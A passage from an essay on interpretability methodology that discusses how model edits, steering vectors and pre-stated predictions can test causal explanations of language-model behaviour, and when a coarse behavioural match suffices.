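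Predictions are stronger evidence when researchers write them down before running the edit. Suppose an explanation predicts, for each of 20 new prompts, whether the edit will change the answer, and gets 18 right. If both outcomes were equally likely for each prompt, guessing would do that well only about once in 5,000 attempts. But the result can't distinguish the explanation from a rival that makes the same 18 predictions, so researchers should choose prompts on which the two disagree. Predicting that a control will fail is just as important. If Wang and Veitch had tested only the heads that their probes selected, the best edit would have seemed to confirm the location. But they also tested random heads, and the prediction that these would do worse was wrong.

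### When a coarse match is enough

Many researchers would reply that these tests are stricter than anyone needs. Two programs can sort lists by different methods and return the same result for every list. Someone who only wants sorted lists can treat them as the same program, and a description of what they do can be true without explaining how they do it. On this view, an edit provides enough understanding if it lets researchers predict and control a model's behaviour in all the cases that matter.

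Every explanation of a model leaves out some detail. Even the circuits of Cheng and colleagues treat each MLP as a single unit and don't explain how it computes its output. Wu, Geiger and colleagues allow for this by defining a simple causal account as a faithful explanation when it predicts the network's behaviour "under the set of interventions we perform". There may be no clear answer to whether an account is faithful independently of any set of interventions.

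In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) use a steering vector to choose which components to change. They measure how closely the average output of each attention head and neuron aligns with the vector, then strengthen or weaken that component with a rank-one update that needs no training. At equal performance on other tasks, the edited models beat the best steering method by 17.2% on safety and 9.8% on truthfulness, and they shortened reasoning by 12.2% more. The edits count as successful if they give more control at the same performance on other tasks, even if fine-tuning had changed other components.

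The sorting programs also show where the reply stops working. One may take a second on a million entries and the other an hour, so anyone who needs to sort long lists has to know the method. For language models, the equivalent cases are often the ones that matter most for safety, such as unusual prompts, deliberate attacks and further training. Glass and colleagues advise people to test a steered model's behaviour again after each round of training. That works for failures common enough to find. If a model fails on one prompt in 100,000, a researcher needs about 300,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing a single failure. A researcher with a correct account of what triggers the behaviour could find such a prompt directly, but one relying on a wrong account, like the word list in the filter, would try the wrong prompts.

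How close the match must be also depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A researcher who only wants less toxic text can use the neuron-rescaling rule of Yang, Sondej and colleagues, whether or not DPO works in a similar way. But the researcher can't tell from the rule's toxicity score, however close it is to DPO's, whether DPO removed the model's ability to write abuse or only made the model less likely to use it.
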